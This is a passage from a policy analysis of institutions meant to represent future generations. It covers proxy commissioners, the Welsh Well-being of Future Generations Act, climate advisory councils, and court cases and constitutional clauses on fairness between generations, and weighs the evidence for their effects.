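| Internal advisory body | Politicians or officials, as in Finland's committee | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder council | Businesses, unions, environmental groups and others | 10 | 8 |

Almost all of these bodies could give advice and publish recommendations, but only four ever had a hard power. Israel's commissioner could delay bills, and Hungary's ombudsman could go to court. Belgium's government must give reasons when it rejects advice from the Federal Council for Sustainable Development. In Wales, public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations.

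Rose also divided policymaking into five stages: choosing which problems to address, drafting a policy, adopting it, carrying it out and evaluating it. Every proxy could help choose problems, and most were involved in carrying out policies. Fewer than half took part in drafting, and only Israel's commissioner had a formal role in adoption. A typical proxy can therefore suggest a subject for a law and comment on how officials apply it, but has no part in deciding what the law requires.

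Formal powers are only a rough guide to influence, since a minister may choose to listen to an adviser. Marianne Takle, who compared Germany with Norway, concludes that bodies representing future generations mainly remind politicians of the future consequences of their decisions. Germany has three bodies that support its work on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, while Norway has no equivalent and is less open about its progress. Transparency is a benefit, but any effect on broader outcomes is hard to see, since the two countries rank almost level on McQuilkin's index.

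### Do strong bodies provoke their own abolition?

Many researchers have concluded from what happened in Israel and Hungary that a proxy for future generations with real power will come into conflict with elected politicians, who will then get rid of it. If weak proxies also achieve little, reformers have to choose between a powerful body that is soon abolished and a lasting one that has little effect.

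Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, tested the first part of this claim on eight independent guardians, excluding a Welsh office that was meant to be temporary. He called a guardian strong if an act of parliament established it and it had at least one hard power.

| Guardian | Active | Design | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | 2001–2006 | Strong | Nobody filled the post after the first term |
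| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008–2011 | Strong | Parliament made it a deputy post |
| Wales's commissioner | Since 2016 | Strong | Still active |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner | Since 2012 | Weaker | Still active |
| Canada's environment commissioner | Since the mid-1990s | Weaker | Still active |
| Malta's guardian | Since 2012 | Weaker | Still active |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Weaker | A new government ended its funding |
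| France's council | 1993–1995 | Weaker | Its president resigned, and nobody refilled the posts |

Two of the three strong guardians closed, compared with two of the five weaker ones. This difference is much too small to show that strong guardians are more likely to close. If you picked three of the eight at random, you would have a 50% chance of picking at least two that closed.

Rose also scored each guardian on its powers, the stages of policymaking and branches of government it could reach, and its legal protection. Out of a possible 21, Hungary's ombudsman scored 19, Israel's commissioner 15, Wales's commissioner 12 and France's council 6. The two highest scorers both closed, which would happen about 21% of the time if closure were unrelated to score. France's council, the lowest scorer, also closed, so Rose suggests that guardians with a medium amount of power survive best. The two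 highest scorers and the lowest would all close by chance only about 7% of the time, but earlier researchers had not predicted that the weakest would close, and it is easy to find a pattern in eight cases after seeing the results.

The closures may have had other causes. All four happened close to a change of government, which can endanger any office associated with the previous one. In Hungary, the same reform ended the independence of the commissioner for national minorities, who became the other deputy. Orbán's coalition was weakening checks on its power in general, so it might have downgraded Fülöp's office even if he had upset nobody. The Israeli case supports the claim better, because members of the Knesset complained about the commissioner's authority. But one clear case shows only that a strong proxy can provoke its own abolition, not that most will.

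The evidence that weak proxies achieve little is also limited, partly because the effects of advice are hard to trace. France's council clearly failed on nuclear testing. Its president, the explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in protest at the government's decision to conduct tests, but they went ahead. But when the members of Malta's guardian resigned because their budget was too small, the government gave the guardian more money and staff. Averchenkova and colleagues find that most dedicated bodies rely on advocacy, reports and bringing people together, and argue that these methods can still shape public debate and improve coordination in government.

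Some philosophers have doubted that a strong guardian for future generations could ever exist, since a parliament that neglects the future has little reason to create one. Rose looked at five conditions that should make creating one easier, such as a growing economy and low unemployment. Wales met four of them when it created its commissioner, but Hungary met only one and Israel none when they created their own guardians. Parliaments that neglect the future can therefore sometimes create strong guardians, perhaps because the drawbacks seem distant at the time. Nobody knows how many similar proposals failed.

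### A duty to answer

Governments could instead be required to respond publicly to a proxy's advice while keeping the final decision. For example, a council might advise against a new motorway because future generations would have to pay for its upkeep. The minister could still build it, but would have to publish reasons for rejecting the advice.

A duty to answer meets part of the Israeli members' objection, because elected politicians still decide what is good and bad. It also gives journalists, opposition parties and sometimes judges a written argument to examine. Of the four proxies with hard powers, the two that could delay decisions or go to court no longer exist, while the Belgian and Welsh ones, which rely on a duty to answer, remain. The Belgian council's survival since 1997 is encouraging, but its members include unions, employers and environmental groups, which may have protected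 it as much as its moderate power did.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a minister can publish a short, polite statement and change nothing. The Belgian council made 15 recommendations in 2022, on subjects from pesticides to how easily people can repair products. To judge its influence, an evaluator would need to know how often ministers changed their plans and whether they would have done so without the council's advice.

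### Climate advisory councils

Rose's count excludes bodies that deal only with climate change. Governments must respond to several of these bodies, whose tasks are also easier for outsiders to check. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, a group of experts who recommend a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. If the government sets a different limit, it must publish its reasons. The committee also reports on progress every year, and the government must respond.

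Because these limits are set in tonnes of greenhouse gases, anyone can check whether the country has kept to them. A commissioner who accuses a government of neglecting "the needs of future generations" has no comparable figure. Britain met its first three limits, which covered 2008 to 2022, but the financial crisis and the pandemic also reduced emissions, so this doesn't prove that the committee caused the cuts. To estimate the committee's effect, evaluators could compare Britain's yearly emissions with a synthetic control.

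Germany's precise emissions limits made it hard for a ministry to deny missing them, but parliament could still weaken the law. The 2019 climate law set a yearly limit for each part of the economy, and a council of five experts checked the results. In 2021 transport produced about 148 million tonnes, 3 million more than the law allowed. The transport ministry then had to propose immediate cuts, and in 2022 the council found its proposals clearly inadequate. In 2024 parliament kept the council but relaxed the law, so that the government now has to act only if forecasts of total emissions are too high two years in a row.

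A body with a narrow task also has no say in many other decisions that affect future generations. A climate council can track carbon dioxide emissions but has no role in deciding whether a country should borrow to pay pensions or when it should close a nuclear waste repository.

### The United Nations and the European Union

In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. It is not legally binding, and governments will review their progress in 2028. *Working for the Wellbeing of Current and Future Generations* (Jackson, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) is a handbook to help governments carry out the declaration, based on reforms that individual countries have already tried. Sophie Howe, the first Welsh commissioner, co-wrote it.

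The UN secretary-general also proposed a special envoy for future generations. Accounts conflict on whether he has appointed one. An envoy would depend on the secretary-general for the job and would have only soft powers over member states.

In 2024, the European Union made one of its commissioners responsible for fairness between generations for the first time. The commissioner, Glenn Micallef, also covers youth, culture and sport. Unlike most of Rose's proxies, he is a full member of the body that drafts almost all of the legislation, the European Commission. But the commissioners decide collectively, and others are in charge of energy, farming and the economy. The Commission's fairness strategy does not bind member states. The European Parliament, which answers to present voters, can dismiss the whole Commission.

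### Public support

Proxies might be harder to abolish if voters valued them. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Survey on Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (2024) asked people in Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States which kinds of proxies they would like. Popular choices included councils of experts, seats in parliament for young people, and debates among legislators about how new laws would affect the future. People also liked a power to sue governments that neglect future generations, similar to the legal power that Hungary's ombudsman lost.

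People give up nothing by supporting an idea in a survey, and few would choose a government based on how it treats a commissioner. Public support for Israel's commissioner grew after the office opened, according to Rose, but this did not save the office. Hungary's ombudsman began with a popular campaign and an almost unanimous vote in parliament, but lost his independence within four years.

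## What has the Welsh law on future generations achieved in ten years?

The Welsh commissioner is the only one of the three guardians Rose classed as strong that is still active. The post is part of a wider scheme that the Welsh parliament, now called the Senedd, created through the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. The Auditor General for Wales, who audits public bodies, has reported on the scheme twice, and a Senedd committee published a long review of it in March 2026.

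### How the Act works

The Act places duties on 56 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and fire services. Each must set and publish objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals. The goals are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, and to have cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language.

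Public bodies must also meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. The Act breaks this principle down into five ways of working:

- **Long term:** balancing short-term needs against long-term ones
- **Prevention:** stopping problems from occurring or getting worse
- **Integration:** considering how an objective affects the seven goals and other bodies' objectives
- **Collaboration:** working with others who can help
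- **Involvement:** including the people whom a decision affects

The Act mostly governs how public bodies reach decisions. A council that wants to close a swimming pool to balance its budget, for example, should consider how this may affect residents' health in twenty years, whether the local health board will bear the cost, and what the swimmers think, but it can still close the pool afterwards. The Act covers living people as well as those not yet born. A healthier Wales is good for today's pensioners too, so a success under the Act does not necessarily help anyone born after 2100.

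Public bodies face three main checks. National indicators measure Wales's progress towards the goals, although a body need not use them to judge its own work. The Auditor General examines whether bodies follow the five ways of working, but he says his duties largely restrict him to examining how they set their objectives. The commissioner gives advice and can carry out a review under section 20 of the Act.

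In such a review, the commissioner can require a public body to provide information unless another law forbids it. The commissioner can then make recommendations, and the body must publish its response. The body can refuse to follow a recommendation if it has a good reason or prefers a different course, although the government's explanatory notes, *Sections 20 to 22*, refer to a "duty to follow recommendations". Derek Walker, the commissioner since 2023, told the Senedd committee that this was "not a strong power, but it is the strongest power that I have". His predecessor, Sophie Howe, used the power twice in seven years. She said that the threat of a review was sometimes enough to make a body act.

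### The cancelled motorway

Supporters of the Act most often credit it with the decision to cancel a relief road for the M4, the main road through south Wales, which is badly congested around Newport. Officials first proposed a relief road in the early 1990s, according to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019). By 2019 the plan was for a 14-mile, six-lane motorway across the Gwent Levels, an area of low-lying farmland and ditches with protected wildlife. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, cancelled it that June.

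Howe had opposed the road, arguing that it would not meet future generations' needs and that the money should go to public transport. In *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, Emily Price reports that Walker still says the Act helped to protect natural habitats and avoid passing huge costs to later generations. But Bill Wadrup, the planning inspector who ran a year-long public inquiry, concluded that the road was in the public interest and that opponents had overstated the environmental harm.

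Drakeford gave his reasons in a decision letter of 4 June 2019, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*. He and the inspector agreed that the road would bring benefits and do damage. Drakeford accepted that the inspector had reached a different conclusion, but said he attached "greater weight than the inspector did" to the environmental damage, according to AOL (2019). He was particularly concerned about wildlife sites and permanent harm to the historic landscape.

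Several other causes could explain the cancellation. The cabinet had already decided in April that the road was unaffordable, according to BBC News (2019). The estimated cost was at least £1.4 billion. The First Minister had also changed. Labour promised the road in its 2016 manifesto under Carwyn Jones, but Drakeford did not mention it in his campaign to succeed Jones, the Denbighshire Free Press reported. Ken Skates, a former transport minister, now says that the road was too expensive when the government was preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

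Walker and Skates each have an interest in their own version of events. Walker's office looks more useful if the Act stopped the road. Skates now leads Welsh Labour and wants a relief road, which is easier to justify if money was the main obstacle in 2019.

The evidence does not show that Wales would have built the road without the Act. The same cabinet would probably still have considered the road unaffordable. Drakeford could also have given the same environmental reasons, because British law had protected important wildlife sites for decades before 2015. The Act was already in force during the inquiry, yet the inspector supported the road. The Act may have made Drakeford take long-term damage more seriously, or made the cancellation easier to defend.

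The dispute has since returned. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, took office after the May 2026 election and ruled out the old route, partly to protect the Gwent Levels (Nicholas Thomas, *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road 'off the table'*). In October it announced an 18-month study of other road schemes. Later that month the Senedd voted by 46 to 44 for a non-binding Labour motion calling for a relief road (Ella Groves, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). A government review estimated that a relief road could now cost about £3 billion (Mark Mansfield, *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road*). The cancellation has kept a motorway off the Gwent Levels for seven years, but has not settled whether Wales will build one there.

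### What the Senedd committee found

The M4 was one of thousands of decisions, whereas *Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee, examined the Act as a whole. Between May and December 2025 the committee collected 59 written submissions, questioned witnesses on five days and heard from nearly 350 citizens, including children and young people.

It found isolated examples of good practice, but little sign that public services as a whole had changed. The Auditor General had reached a similar conclusion in his 2025 report, *No Time to Lose*. He thought the Act was influencing long-term planning and some everyday decisions, but found that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit consideration. He said the health service in particular still needed to improve. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals.

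Involvement was the weakest of the five ways of working. Citizens praised a few projects in Swansea and Torfaen, but more often said public bodies ignored their views on housing, the environment and local services. One participant said the council listened only about minor matters, "like picking benches for a park". Research by Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University found that some public bodies had made only simple changes to how they involved people, or none.

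The committee considered the failure to invest in prevention the most urgent problem. Under the Act, a health board should try to prevent illness decades from now, but it must also treat today's patients within a short-term budget. Walker wanted the government to reserve a growing share of money for prevention. The Auditor General suggested also considering other methods, such as pooling budgets across services. The government rejected both recommendations. It argued that reserved funding would leave public bodies less free to manage their budgets, and that prevention should influence every decision, which makes it hard to count separately. The committee did not accept this and asked the next government to reconsider.

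Citizens and community groups who gave evidence said that public awareness of the Act was low. The Building Communities Trust, a charity, said that many of the groups it works with knew little or nothing about it. In a survey of people and organisations with an interest in the commissioner's work, nearly 80% claimed at least a fairly good understanding of the Act, but this reveals little about the general public. Jane Davidson, a former minister who helped to originate the Act, said that it attracts worldwide interest while many people in Wales do not know it exists. Low awareness weakens the Act because citizens who have never heard of it cannot use it to hold a council to account.

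Some organisations also complained about paperwork. The Act created public services boards, which bring together the council, health board, fire service and environmental regulator in each area. These boards cannot employ staff or hold budgets. Every five years they must assess local well-being and write a plan, and Vale of Glamorgan Council said preparing these documents takes nearly half of each cycle. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which organisations use the language of the Act while working against its aims.

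### Why nobody can put a value on it

The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner's office receives about £1.6 million a year to guide almost £30 billion of public spending. That is roughly £1 for every £19,000 of that spending.

The office would therefore need only a tiny effect to cover its cost. If its advice made that spending 0.01% more valuable, the gain would be £3 million a year, almost twice the office's budget. But an auditor would be very unlikely to detect such a small improvement, since a cold winter or a rise in fuel prices could easily hide it. The Auditor General had not assessed the Act's value for money, and told the Equality and Social Justice Committee that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible.

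Many witnesses nevertheless thought the commissioner was good value. Their opinion has some weight, because council officials can tell whether advice was useful to them. But it does not show that the advice led to better decisions, let alone that later people will benefit. It also leaves out most of the Act's cost, including the time staff in 56 public bodies spend on objectives, plans and reports. The Institute of Welsh Affairs wanted auditors or another Senedd committee to examine how the office spends its money and what that spending achieves.

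It is also hard to tell which policies the Act caused. Several witnesses, including Howe, said they could not be sure whether a policy resulted from the Act or from something else. The pandemic, Brexit and rising living costs all hit Wales during the Act's first ten years and diverted attention from long-term goals. These events may have hidden some of the Act's benefits, but supporters would still need evidence that those benefits existed.

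The same problem affects most lists of the Act's achievements. Stephen Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* mentions a new school curriculum, wider action on river pollution and more Welsh vegetables in school meals. It also cites research from Bangor University that values the benefits of taking part in the arts at £588 million a year or more. That figure covers the arts in Wales, not the effect of the commissioner, and he has yet to secure the culture bill he wants. The claim about rivers is more specific. Walker is said to have made the government tackle pollution in all rivers instead of only protected ones, and evaluators could test this by comparing the government's plans before and after he intervened.

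The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050, who tells today's readers, "Because you were bold, the air is clean". Her praise is invented, and a real constituent might have had complaints, for example about housing.

### The evaluation that the government has not agreed to

In 2025 the Welsh Government brought in Adrian Kay, a policy researcher, to design an evaluation of the Act that would probably take several years. He outlined a possible approach, and officials began to consider options and costs. But the government postponed any decision until after the May 2026 election because it could not commit its successor. By March 2026, almost eleven years after the Act became law, the government had not agreed to carry out the evaluation.

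Walker said he had expected closer involvement in designing the study. His knowledge would be useful, but his office would be one of the study's main subjects. The government has a similar conflict of interest, since the Act applies to ministers as well as to councils and hospitals.

The evaluators would also have to work with inconsistent records. Public bodies set their own objectives over different periods, some longer than a decade, and measure progress differently. Walker told the committee that this made it impossible to assess progress towards those objectives. Eight of the 56 bodies came under the Act only in 2024, so an evaluator could compare them with similar bodies that joined earlier. That might show whether the Act changes how organisations plan, though eight bodies are too few to judge much from their results.

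The committee also asked the next government for a quicker review of which laws, policies and guidance need to change. It wanted draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in place before the 2030 election. Such a review could fix obvious faults in the Act without measuring what the Act has achieved.

### Who appoints and pays the commissioner

Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner after consulting a committee of the Welsh parliament, and they fund the office. They therefore choose and pay someone whose job includes reviewing their decisions. Howe's opposition to the M4 shows that a commissioner can still disagree with ministers, but the arrangement gives every commissioner a reason to be careful.

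The problem is most obvious with section 20 reviews, which are expensive. The office used to save money in quieter years to pay for them, but a change in accounting rules stopped it from keeping reserves. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee called this "unacceptable" and asked ministers to fix it before the election. The committee also suggested that the Senedd should eventually appoint and fund the commissioner itself, with a law in place by early 2029 so that the Senedd could choose Walker's successor. This would make the office less dependent on the government, but politicians elected by living voters would still control it.

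The committee disagreed with the government about enforcement. Several environmental groups and councils complained that the Act "lacks teeth". Three organisations said nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. However, Stephen Price reports that a seaweed farm relied on it in a successful appeal against a short licence. Jane Hutt, the minister then responsible, said the government had chosen not to give people enforceable rights because the Act was meant to encourage better decisions.

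Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, thought that judges could already enforce some parts of the Act, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. These duties are mainly procedural. A judge could rule that a council had failed to consider the long term, but would have limited scope to decide whether its decision was right.

The committee recommended considering whether the commissioner should be able to go to court when a decision conflicts with the Act's principles and goals. Howe preferred a narrower power, which the commissioner could use only when a body failed to comply with a section 20 review. Other witnesses, including some from the health service, feared that tougher enforcement would make public bodies concentrate on legal compliance and stop cooperating. Two academics also cited Israel's commissioner as a warning against making the office too powerful.

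Howe's version would be easier for judges to apply. The seven goals often conflict, and the Act does not rank them. Supporters of the M4 relief road could have argued that it would make Wales more prosperous, and opponents that it would make Wales less resilient. A judge choosing between these arguments would be making much the same judgement as Drakeford did.

### After the 2026 election

The 2026 election ended 27 years of Labour government in Wales, but the commissioner remained in post. Two weeks later, in *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) welcomed several of the new government's commitments that matched his recommendations, including a national food strategy and more Welsh ownership of renewable energy.

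A match does not show that he influenced them. Adam Price, now the energy minister, proposed a community energy law in 2024, the year before Walker published his recommendations. Price and his party may have reached the same view independently, or the commissioner's office may have helped popularise the idea earlier.

Walker also began his first section 20 review, Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy"). It examines how ministers and public bodies can speed up the move to renewable energy while giving communities more of the benefits, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*. He planned to collect views in July and August and announce the exact focus in October. Public bodies must respond to his recommendations, so their replies should be better evidence of influence than a general speech or report.

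But the government confirmed in July that it would carry out its own comprehensive review of energy policy, as Martin Shipton reports in *Welsh Government confirms review of energy policy*. If ministers later expand community energy, an evaluator will have to separate the effect of Walker's review from that of the government's. Recording ministers' plans before Walker publishes his recommendations would help.

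In November 2026 Walker asked ministers to stop approving new AI data centres until they had issued national guidance. Walker wanted them to consider the data centres' combined demand for water and energy, and to involve local communities earlier. Wales had about 154 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2024, and five proposed projects would add more than 1,400, according to Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?*.

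Stephen Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that Walker's office commissioned a poll in which 66% of people said they were concerned about data centres' effect on natural resources. The poll supports Walker's claim that many living people are worried. But people can worry about water use without wanting a pause, and later generations might value the jobs or technology as well as the water. The pause Walker proposes would at least give Wales time to examine those effects before building data centres.

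The government replied that existing planning rules provided strong checks, and promised an update on its data centre policy by the end of the year. On 2 December, Adam Price announced that the government was talking to a private investor about a data centre and energy park at Nant Helen, a former opencast coal mine, according to Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*. Walker has no power to stop the project. He could begin another section 20 review, but ministers could approve the data centre while he was still gathering evidence.

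## Do courts, constitutions and protected funds do better than officials?

The Welsh commissioner can advise ministers not to approve a data centre, but a judge can cancel the approval. A constitutional clause can go further and bar ministers and ordinary parliamentary majorities from making certain decisions, and a protected fund can keep money out of the yearly budget. In each case, living people make a decision harder to reverse because they expect that they or their successors will later be tempted to reverse it.

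### The public trust and the planetary trust

Under the public trust doctrine, a government holds some natural resources for the public and may not simply give them away. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public trust and intergenerational equity* traces the American version to a Supreme Court case of 1842. The best-known case, decided in 1892, concerned more than 1,000 acres of lakebed along the Chicago shore that the Illinois legislature had given to a railway company in 1869. The legislature took the land back in 1873, and the Supreme Court upheld that reversal because a legislature could not permanently give up control of a harbour that the whole public needed. The doctrine therefore let later legislators undo a bad decision by their predecessors.

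American courts have mostly applied the public trust doctrine to water and shorelines. In 1983 California's Supreme Court ruled that the state had to reconsider how much water Los Angeles could take from the streams that feed Mono Lake. In 1994 regulators set a target level for the lake about 17 feet above its level at the time. The lake rose, but by 2024 it had still not reached the target.

In *The Planetary Trust* (1984), the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss proposed extending the idea to the whole planet. Each generation would hold the earth's natural and cultural resources in trust for all generations, and would have to leave the planet in no worse condition than it found it. Each generation would also be a beneficiary, so it could use what it held. In a later book she divided the duty into three: keeping a diversity of resources so that later people have choices, maintaining environmental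 quality, and giving everyone fair access to what earlier generations left.

No court supervises a whole generation, so Weiss's idea has entered the law piecemeal. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, she reports that national courts in more than 20 countries have referred to fairness between generations or considered future people's interests. India's Supreme Court came closest to creating an actual trust. In 2014 it ruled that iron ore mining in Goa could resume only if a permanent fund for future generations received part of the proceeds, and it asked experts to recommend a yearly limit on extraction.

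### Who may sue for the unborn

Courts traditionally hear only people who have suffered harm themselves, a requirement known as standing. India's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement so that citizens could sue on behalf of others too poor, ill-informed or incapacitated to do so. Some legal scholars see lawsuits on behalf of the unborn as a natural next step, according to Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey.

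In *Oposa v Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court ruled that children could sue on behalf of later generations and enforce their own constitutional right to a healthy environment. The lawyer Antonio Oposa had sued the environment secretary for a group of children, including his own, who also claimed to represent unborn generations. They said the government had licensed 3.89 million hectares for logging when only about 850,000 hectares of virgin forest remained, and they wanted every licence cancelled. A trial judge had dismissed the case, and the Supreme Court's ruling revived it.

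But the court cancelled no licences. It sent the case back for trial, and the plaintiffs, who would have had to add the logging companies as defendants, did not pursue it. The Philippine legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan argues in *The end of cute* (2015) that naming future generations made no difference, because the children could have won the same ruling by relying on their own rights. Court rules from 2010 let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of the unborn, but a living person must still bring the case and could usually do so in their own name.

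Gatmaytan allows that future people's interests could matter, but only if they changed what the plaintiffs asked for. For example, a judge might order a company to make a waste store safe for a century if she considered only living children, but require much stronger containers if she considered people living in the year 3000. *Oposa* did not raise such a question.

### What judges are willing to order

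In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government in *Juliana v United States*, joined by the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian for future generations. They argued that the government had violated their constitutional rights and its duties under the public trust doctrine by promoting fossil fuels, and they asked the court to order a national plan to cut emissions.

In 2020 an appeals court dismissed the case by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was harming some of the plaintiffs and that federal policy had contributed. But they thought that designing and supervising the plan the plaintiffs wanted was a job for elected politicians. The dissenting judge replied that a court could still order the government to act, even if this would only reduce the harm. The plaintiffs tried to revive the case with narrower demands, but the Supreme Court declined to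 hear it in March 2025. The case had lasted almost ten years without going to trial.

Sixteen young people in Montana won a narrower claim in *Held v Montana*. The state's constitution requires it to maintain a "clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations, but a state law barred officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews of projects. A judge struck down that law after a trial in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling by six votes to one in December 2024. The plaintiffs could rely on the constitution's text, and the judges only had to strike down a law rather than write an energy policy.

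Montana's legislators responded to the ruling in 2025 by rewriting the review rules. Officials can now assess emissions from some projects, but they still cannot refuse a permit solely because of an unfavourable review. A mine that would have opened before the ruling can therefore probably still open.

The German case *Neubauer* went further. A 2019 law required Germany to cut emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but left most of the rules for later years undecided. Young people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2021.

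1. Germany can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if it is to do its share under the Paris Agreement. Government advisers put the remainder at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020.
2. The law would let Germany use all but about 1 billion tonnes of this by 2030.
3. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so a country with so little left would have to restrict daily life severely.
4. The law therefore already threatened the plaintiffs' future freedom, and parliament had to spread the burden more fairly by planning beyond 2030.

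The judges called this threat an "advance interference-like effect", according to Verfassungsblog's *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2022). They also held that courts could enforce Article 20a of the constitution, which requires the state to protect nature with future generations in mind. But they did not accept that people who do not yet exist have fundamental rights. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations* considers this focus on the living an advantage because it avoids objections to granting rights to people not yet born. The drawback is that a plaintiff born in 2005 has no personal freedom at stake after about 2100.

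### From a judgment to an outcome

The German parliament responded to *Neubauer* within months, raising its 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65% and moving the net-zero date from 2050 to 2045. The ruling explains much of the speed. But the European Union had just tightened its own 2030 target, so Germany would have had to do more anyway, and an election was approaching. In 2024, parliament weakened the law's enforcement.

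A Dutch case provides better evidence that a court changed emissions themselves. The environmental group Urgenda won an order requiring the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2019. Official forecasters had expected a cut of about 23%. The actual cut was about 25%, after the government closed a coal plant early and took other measures. But the pandemic and a mild winter also reduced emissions, which rose again in 2021. The order probably caused some of the reduction, but the country might well have missed the target in a normal year.

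Other court victories led to less action. In 2018 Colombia's Supreme Court ordered the government to agree a pact with citizens to protect the Amazon for later generations. Officials missed the deadline, and deforestation nationwide rose in 2020 and 2021. It had fallen sharply by 2023, but Colombia then had a new government, and an armed group that controlled much of the forest had restricted felling. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland's climate policy violated the rights of members of an association of older women. Two months later, both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough.

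A court can also protect a place mainly by delaying a project. In 1997 Chile's Supreme Court overturned the government's approval of a $350 million project to log 270,000 hectares in Tierra del Fuego. *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (González-Ricoy, Intergenerational Justice Review, 2016) uses the case to show how a constitutional right can override a government's decision. The company later won a new approval but ran into financial trouble. Goldman Sachs acquired the land through unpaid debts and gave it to a conservation charity in 2004. The forest might have been logged without the ruling, but the ruling did not secure its future.

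### The International Court of Justice

In March 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what governments must do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led the campaign for the request. In July 2025 the judges answered unanimously that states have binding duties under treaties and general international law to prevent serious harm to the climate. A state that breaches these duties may have to stop the conduct and, if the causal link to the damage is clear enough, pay compensation.

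The opinion gives future people a smaller role than the question suggested. The international judges treated fairness between generations as a "manifestation of equity in the general sense" and told states to give due regard to later people's interests. *The climate opinion that validates us*, a column in the Philippine newspaper Daily Guardian, overstates the similarity when it says this reflects the *Oposa* doctrine "almost verbatim". The Philippine judges decided who could bring a case for the unborn, whereas the international judges used fairness between generations to help interpret other duties and appointed nobody to enforce them.

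The opinion is advisory, so it has most effect when other courts or governments use it. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. It ordered the government to set binding emission targets and prepare the island for rising seas. The claim concerned people who live there now and rested mainly on European human rights law. Vanuatu proposed a General Assembly resolution to put the opinion into practice, and the United States pressed Vanuatu to withdraw it.

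### What constitutions promise

In 2021, 81 of 196 constitutions, or 41%, mentioned future generations, according to Verfassungsblog. Averchenkova and colleagues put the share at more than half, but they cite research by the two scholars behind the Verfassungsblog figure, so the lower number seems safer. It is somewhat out of date, because at least five countries have adopted new constitutions since then, including Kazakhstan in 2026, according to the Comparative Constitutions Project. Even if all five had added a mention, the share would be only 44%, though amendments elsewhere could have raised it further. Fifteen of the 27 EU member states have constitutional commitments to future generations, according to JESC (2025), a Jesuit policy centre in Brussels.

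These counts include very different promises. Kenya's preamble expresses a determination to sustain the environment for future generations, but a citizen could hardly win a case on that sentence alone. Malawi lists the rights of future generations among the goals of national policy, which can guide how judges interpret other laws. The Dominican Republic makes protecting the environment for future generations a duty of the state, and Bolivia grants them a right to a healthy environment. Duties and rights usually give a plaintiff a stronger legal basis, although judges can still interpret them narrowly. Norway's Supreme Court did so in 2020, when environmental groups used the constitution to challenge oil licences in the Barents Sea. The court accepted that the environmental clause had legal force, but set a very high threshold for overruling parliament and upheld the licences.

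Bhutan's constitution makes an unusually precise promise to keep at least 60% of the country under forest "for all time". Averchenkova and colleagues present Bhutan as a success because about 71% is forest today. But forest already covered more than 60% when the constitution took effect in 2008, so the clause has not yet had to stop a government that wanted to let forest cover fall below that level.

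### Do environmental rights improve the environment?

Researchers have studied environmental rights more than clauses about future generations, because more constitutions contain them. The Canadian lawyer David Boyd found in 2012 that 78 of 92 countries with a constitutional right to a healthy environment had strengthened their environmental laws after adopting it. He also found that countries with the right tended to have smaller ecological footprints. The first result is weaker evidence for the right's effect than it looks, because most countries have strengthened their environmental laws since the 1970s, with or without the right. The second could arise because governments that already cared about the environment were more willing to adopt the right.

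The economists Christopher Jeffords and Lanse Minkler tried to address this problem in a 2016 study. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes a country more likely to adopt a right but doesn't otherwise affect its environment. Suppose countries with recently written constitutions are more likely to include environmental rights simply because such rights were fashionable at the time. If those countries also have cleaner water, the rights may be responsible. Jeffords and Minkler found that constitutional environmental rights were associated with better scores on the Environmental Performance Index, which combines measures such as air quality and habitat protection.

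The result depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. In the example, countries with new constitutions may also have new governments, new industries or more foreign aid, any of which could affect their water. The index also describes current conditions and policies, so a country could score well on clean water now while causing problems that people will face in 2150.

The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found in 2020 that constitutional rights which organisations can use, such as those of trade unions and religious groups, tend to restrain governments better than rights that individuals must defend alone. They did not study environmental rights, but their explanation fits the climate cases, most of which depended on an organisation with lawyers and money. A clause for future generations may therefore achieve little in a country without such groups.

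### Limits on public debt

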